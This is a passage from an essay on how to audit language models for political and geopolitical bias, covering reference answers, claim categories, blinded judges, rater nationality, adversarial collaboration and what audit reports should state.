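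In real studies too, direction is sometimes more stable than level. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) calculated models' agreement with political parties in two ways. The agreement levels differed by 3 to 8 percentage points, but the left-to-right pattern and the results of every reported test stayed the same. However, the models' apparent politics changed with the instrument used to measure them, so direction won't necessarily hold when the measurement changes.

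People disagree about how to read a spread of results. *IPMAN* distinguishes focusing on the estimates from focusing on the specifications, meaning the choices that produced them. It cites a political science study with 3.6 billion specifications, whose results seemed to show that research in the field lacks robustness. In an audit, the choices matter more. Three of the four references in the table give a positive gap for Taiwan, but that doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that the model suppresses information. Adding 20 similar American models would raise the share to 23 out of 24 without adding much evidence.

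The auditor also has to exclude unreasonable references. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) had AI agents analyse one question about immigration and welfare in over 6,000 ways, of which 4,392 passed quality control and independent review. The Kremlin's denial would fail such a review as a reference for what happened in Bucha. The auditor could still use it to measure how closely a model follows Moscow, if it is labelled for that purpose. Excluding a reference is a political choice, so the auditor should list the exclusions and the reasons for them.

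This design takes more time because there are more references to write and defend, and it often produces a range instead of a single number. It also can't reveal an error that all the references share. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested each of its main claims with two judge models and three statistical methods. Yet both judges missed more than half of the state-aligned framing that human raters had found (56% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 54% for GPT-5.5). In the human-checked sample, Claude missed all six cases from non-Chinese models and a smaller share of those from Chinese ones. Six cases are very few, but if the pattern is real, Claude's scores exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

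### A reference for each kind of claim

Using several references for every question would make some false claims seem more credible than they are. An auditor can avoid this by splitting each question into separate claims and choosing a suitable reference for each, which could be one answer, a range, or several positions, each attributed to those who hold it.

Even a single event can need more than one form of reference answer. According to *A Sino-Japanese Controversy*, the tribunals in Nanjing and Tokyo both estimated about 20,000 cases of rape and damage to a third of Nanjing's buildings, but they gave different death tolls. An auditor could use one answer for whether the Nanjing Massacre happened, narrow ranges for the two figures the tribunals agreed on, and a much wider range for the death toll, with a source for each estimate.

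The auditor should then report each kind of claim separately. Suppose a model gives 100 answers:

| Kind of claim | Answers | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented event | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Quantity | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Label or sovereignty | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| All | 100 | 45 | 45% |

A single headline rate of 45% would mostly reflect the auditor's treatment of labels and sovereignty. If the audit reports separate rates, readers who reject that treatment can still use the other two results. For labels and sovereignty, the auditor should also count omitted positions separately from positions stated as fact.

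*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) compared models' answers to questions about four East Asian disputes with reference answers giving the Korean, Chinese and Japanese positions. It asked each question in the three countries' languages and in English. A Korean model consistently favoured Korea, even when asked in other languages. Questions in Japanese rarely produced answers that sided with Japan. Because the researchers recorded whose position each answer matched, they didn't have to decide who owned the disputed islands.

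But the researchers used the same method for the "comfort women", whom Japan's military exploited in wartime brothels. That dispute includes documented events as well as arguments about responsibility, and a country's position is a poor reference for what happened. The researchers also counted many neutral or non-committal replies to open questions as invalid. An auditor who wants answers that state who holds each position would have to separate empty replies from those that explain every side, because the latter may be the best answers.

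The auditor has the extra work of sorting the claims and can still put one in the wrong category. An auditor sympathetic to a government could classify a documented massacre as a disputed label, and a hostile one could classify a disputed label as a fact. Two people with different views can sort the claims independently. If they disagree about a claim, the auditor can score it both ways.

### Fixing references and hiding sources

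The auditor should write the references, weights and pass marks before testing, and deposit a dated copy where nobody can change it unnoticed. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applied a similar rule to AI agents that reanalysed 324 papers. One agent finalised the list of alternative analyses before any agent could run one, and no agent could read published critiques of the paper being reanalysed. If the auditor finds a mistake in a reference after testing, correcting it is reasonable as long as the report gives the scores before and after the change. Writing the references in advance doesn't make them fair, since an auditor can still commit to a biased one.

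Whoever scores the answers should not know where they came from. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models rate identical policies that were randomly described as supported by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated policies substantially lower when China or Russia was said to support them. DeepSeek was the main exception. A judge model might similarly mark down an answer if it knows the answer came from a Chinese developer. Telling the judge to be fair may not help much. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) found that simple instructions against bias had only a limited effect on which country's account of history models preferred.

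Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't always change the result. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), the judges compared answers to prompts that named different nationalities, and their instructions originally named the model that wrote each answer. With the model names included, the Llama judge flagged answers for one nationality 2.38 times as often as for another, and without them the ratio was 2.63. Replacing the judge made a bigger difference. A Mistral judge gave a ratio of 4.96, and two Gemma judges flagged nearly everything.

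Removing a model's name is easy, but hiding the language of an answer is harder. The auditor has to translate the answers into a common language, either one of the originals or a third, and translation can soften or sharpen their wording. Official phrases may also remain recognizable after translation and reveal the source.

### Raters from opposed countries

Human raters' politics can affect their judgments. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) describes the hostile media phenomenon, in which people see news coverage as biased against their side whatever its actual position. *Do You Think It's Biased?* (2021) also found that political orientation influences how people perceive media bias. Nationality matters too. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), raters from several countries labelled the same English posts for hate speech, and raters from culturally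 distant countries agreed significantly less than randomly formed groups did. A comparable test with answers about Taiwan or Bucha would be more useful to auditors.

Raters with opposed politics can still agree on which way a model leans. Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth showed 10,007 Americans anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The Democrats' judgement is particularly informative because partisans tend to see neutral coverage as biased against their own side (the hostile media phenomenon). But both groups were American, and the study measured perceived slant, which may differ from accuracy.

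An auditor of answers about Taiwan could recruit raters from China, Taiwan and a country with less at stake. The auditor should report each group's ratings separately, because an average would depend on how many raters came from each country. Fewer answers will be flagged by all the groups, but those answers are more persuasive evidence, provided that the Chinese raters can answer anonymously and without risk. Recruiting such raters is slow and expensive, and, as with V-Dem's experts, those who volunteer may be unusually critical of their government.

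Judge models are cheaper than human raters, but they don't fully reproduce human judgements. In *Poli-Bias*, two people rated 50 pairs of answers blind. They agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) more than they agreed with Claude (0.50) or the Chinese model GLM-4.7 (0.33). *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that all the models it tested on political stance softened strong judgements towards neutral ones. An auditor who used such a judge could miss slant in every country's models, even if judges from rival countries agreed. Guey and colleagues' American and Chinese judges gave the same score 97.9% of the time. On 150 of the hardest cases, the American judge matched a human rater 82.7% of the time, though it reversed the direction of the stance in only 4.7% of them.

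### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and ideally agree in advance on what each possible result would mean. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), which offers a template for such projects, cites a 1988 example in which psychologists jointly designed experiments to settle a dispute about goal-setting. For an audit, a critic and a defender of Beijing's position on Taiwan could write the questions and references together. They could still disagree about Taiwan, as long as they agreed that each reference states both positions fairly.

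The method is harder to use when no experiment can settle a dispute. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports finding no philosophy journal article that used a rigorous adversarial strategy. Like philosophical disputes, disputes about labels and sovereignty can't be settled by experiment, so collaborators may have to publish two references and explain where they differ.

The joint report by Chinese and Japanese historians took three years and ran to 549 pages, according to History News Network's *New study on Nanking fails to bridge Japan, China history divide*. The two sides agreed that Japan had waged an "act of aggression" against China, though they couldn't settle the death toll in Nanjing. Few auditors have three years, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Two researchers could do a smaller version in a few weeks by drafting references separately and then comparing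 them. Both sides might still share an interest in leaving something out, or exclude a third party to the dispute. For example, a reference on Taiwan by researchers from Beijing and Washington might misrepresent people in Taipei.

### What an audit report should state

Readers need enough detail to replace the auditor's reference with their own and recalculate the result. The report should therefore include:

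- **The references.** The full text of each one, its sources and version, who wrote it, when they fixed it, and any later changes. The report should also list the references the auditor rejected and why.
- **The kind of claim.** Which questions concern events, quantities, labels or sovereignty, with separate results for each.
- **All the results.** Scores against every reference, and the choices that reverse a finding. If the auditor scored answers by which of two accounts they were closer to, as Ortu and colleagues did, the report should not call the closer ones true.
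- **The underlying rates.** Each model's rate in each language, on sensitive and control topics, with the number of questions and a margin of error. Differences and ratios alone aren't enough.
- **The scoring rules.** How the auditor counted refusals, deflections and omissions, with the code or instructions. Small details matter: the original filter in *Refusal Is Not Scored* missed 20 refusals because Llama had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe.
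- **The raters and judges.** Their countries or developers, what they knew about each answer's source, how often they agreed, and their estimated error rates. If the raters' nationality or politics could affect the result, the report should give each group's ratings.

Auditors should name the reference when they state a finding. For the invented model that refused equally often in both languages, an auditor could write: "The model refused 36% of sensitive questions in both Chinese and English, while the comparison model refused 4% in Chinese and 1% in English. The model refused 6% of control questions in each language, compared with 1% for the comparison model. We found no cross-language gap, but the model refused far more sensitive questions than the comparison model in both languages. We have not shown that the model knew the answers."
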